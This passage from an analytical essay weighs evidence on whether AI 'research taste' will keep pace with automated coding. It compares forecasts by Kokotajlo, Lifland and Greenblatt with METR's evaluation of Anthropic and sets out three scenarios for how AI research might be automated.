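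Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic removed so much of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Other critics doubt the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its staff's tasks and finds that the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

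Staff estimates are a weak guide too. Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Using 12 as the current coding uplift in Kokotajlo's August calculation would put the automated coder in early 2027. But Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled in speed. Either the staff overestimate their gains or most of the gains don't reach the parts of research that limit progress, and probably both are true.

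Mowshowitz is right that some of this should not have been a surprise, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. His own forecast, just under even odds for 2027, seems to fit the evidence better than "likely". Progress is probably accelerating, but inferring from this that an AI will choose research as well as the best people still requires an assumption about research taste.

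### If taste improves alongside engineering

The November forecasts depend on taste keeping up with engineering. METR's February model, which treats the two as one skill, makes a similar assumption. The interval between automated coding and automated research would then be short. In August, Kokotajlo's medians for the two were about a year apart. Lifland's were probably closer still, since his median for the superhuman AI researcher was around 2030. (The gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the interval a forecaster expects.)

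In its June essay, Anthropic describes the less conservative reading of its evidence, in which research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they learned to explain jokes, work out what people believe and solve riddles about language. The analogy isn't very strong, because a person can check the explanation of a joke in seconds, but it can take months to find out that a research direction is bad.

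TasteVal provides better support, because the best model already outperformed the experts on its problems. If companies can build thousands of such problems, models can practise choosing experiments much as they practised coding. It is not yet known whether skill at choices that take hours carries over to choices that take months.

If it does, agents should do much better in new shadow evaluations by the end of 2027. Some authors should accept the agent's paper, ideally without knowing that an AI wrote it. Agents should also drop a failing approach while they still have the budget to try another, and the proposal an agent ranks highest should clearly beat one picked at random from its own proposals. Within companies, agents should be doing a noticeable share of high-level planning, and some work should have reached AL5, the level with no human involvement. Anthropic had no work at that level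 in August 2026.

If agents took over nearly all the coding by mid-2027 but were no better at choosing research questions by the end of that year, that would be strong evidence against this view.

### If taste lags by years

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* for Redwood Research, expected a longer gap. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation of AI research by then was unlikely. In most scenarios he could imagine where full automation arrived before 2028, it followed a fairly large breakthrough.

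Greenblatt's argument covers the whole job of AI research, including both coding and research taste. Later estimates have weakened the coding part more than the rest. He measured a doubling time for task length of about 135 days in 2025, and most later estimates are somewhat shorter. But his doubt about whether AI can go from completing long tasks to carrying out whole research programmes doesn't depend on that figure.

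The case studies are the best evidence for a lag, because poor judgement spoiled agents' projects in the shadow evaluations and again when newer models worked on the 15 open problems in science. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

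Anthropic also says that more data and computing might be unable to produce great research judgement, in which case AI might need a new idea as important as the transformer. It thinks such a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This is weak evidence about research judgement, which is one of the abilities companies find hardest to measure.

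The length of any lag between automated coding and automated research depends on how much AI speeds up the remaining work. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that if a superhuman coder still lacked something that needed a scientific advance, people working without AI would take about five years to supply it. The speed-ups they assumed would cut that to around half a year, while the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's estimate would cut it to about three years. A forecaster could therefore agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland about what is missing and still expect a lag of years.

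On this view, a leading company might be close to automating its coding by the end of 2027, but authors would still be rejecting agents' papers because the experiments were too small and the conclusions too broad. Agents might score well on problems like TasteVal's without a similar gain on questions that have no metric. Companies would be running many more experiments per researcher while the rate of progress levelled off, and competing harder than ever for the few people who choose experiments well.

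### If people keep choosing and agents do the rest

Anthropic's conservative reading is that Claude never acquires good research taste and people mainly set directions, which the company puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. Anthropic says it is probably heading towards a future like this, in which people still set directions and judge results, but it leaves open whether AI will later go further.

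The interval between automated coding and automated research would then have no definite end, but progress could still speed up a great deal. The strongest evidence for this is METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled while human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. A company evidently doesn't need an AI with superhuman taste to go faster. The Indian Express also quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

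The share of the work that people still do limits how much research each person can direct. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, each person can direct 20 times as much research as before. At 1%, it would be 100 times. Anthropic imagines a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Unless people start to choose directions less carefully, choosing them can be no more than 1% of the work for the lower figure, and no more than 0.1% for the higher one. Twenty times as many projects would also need far more chips.

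By the end of 2027, most of the work at such a company should be at AL4, where AI leads, and almost none at AL5. Each researcher should be directing many more projects than in 2026, without a higher failure rate. When companies experiment with letting agents set a research agenda, people should still be better at it.

Tests of the models alone could give the same results if taste were lagging and holding progress back. To tell these two cases apart, an outsider would need to know whether overall progress had kept accelerating while people chose the research, and whether the cause was better use of agents or just more chips. A deliberate slowdown would make this harder. Anthropic's chief executive has called for one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported the idea, so the pace could fall in 2027 for reasons unrelated to research taste.
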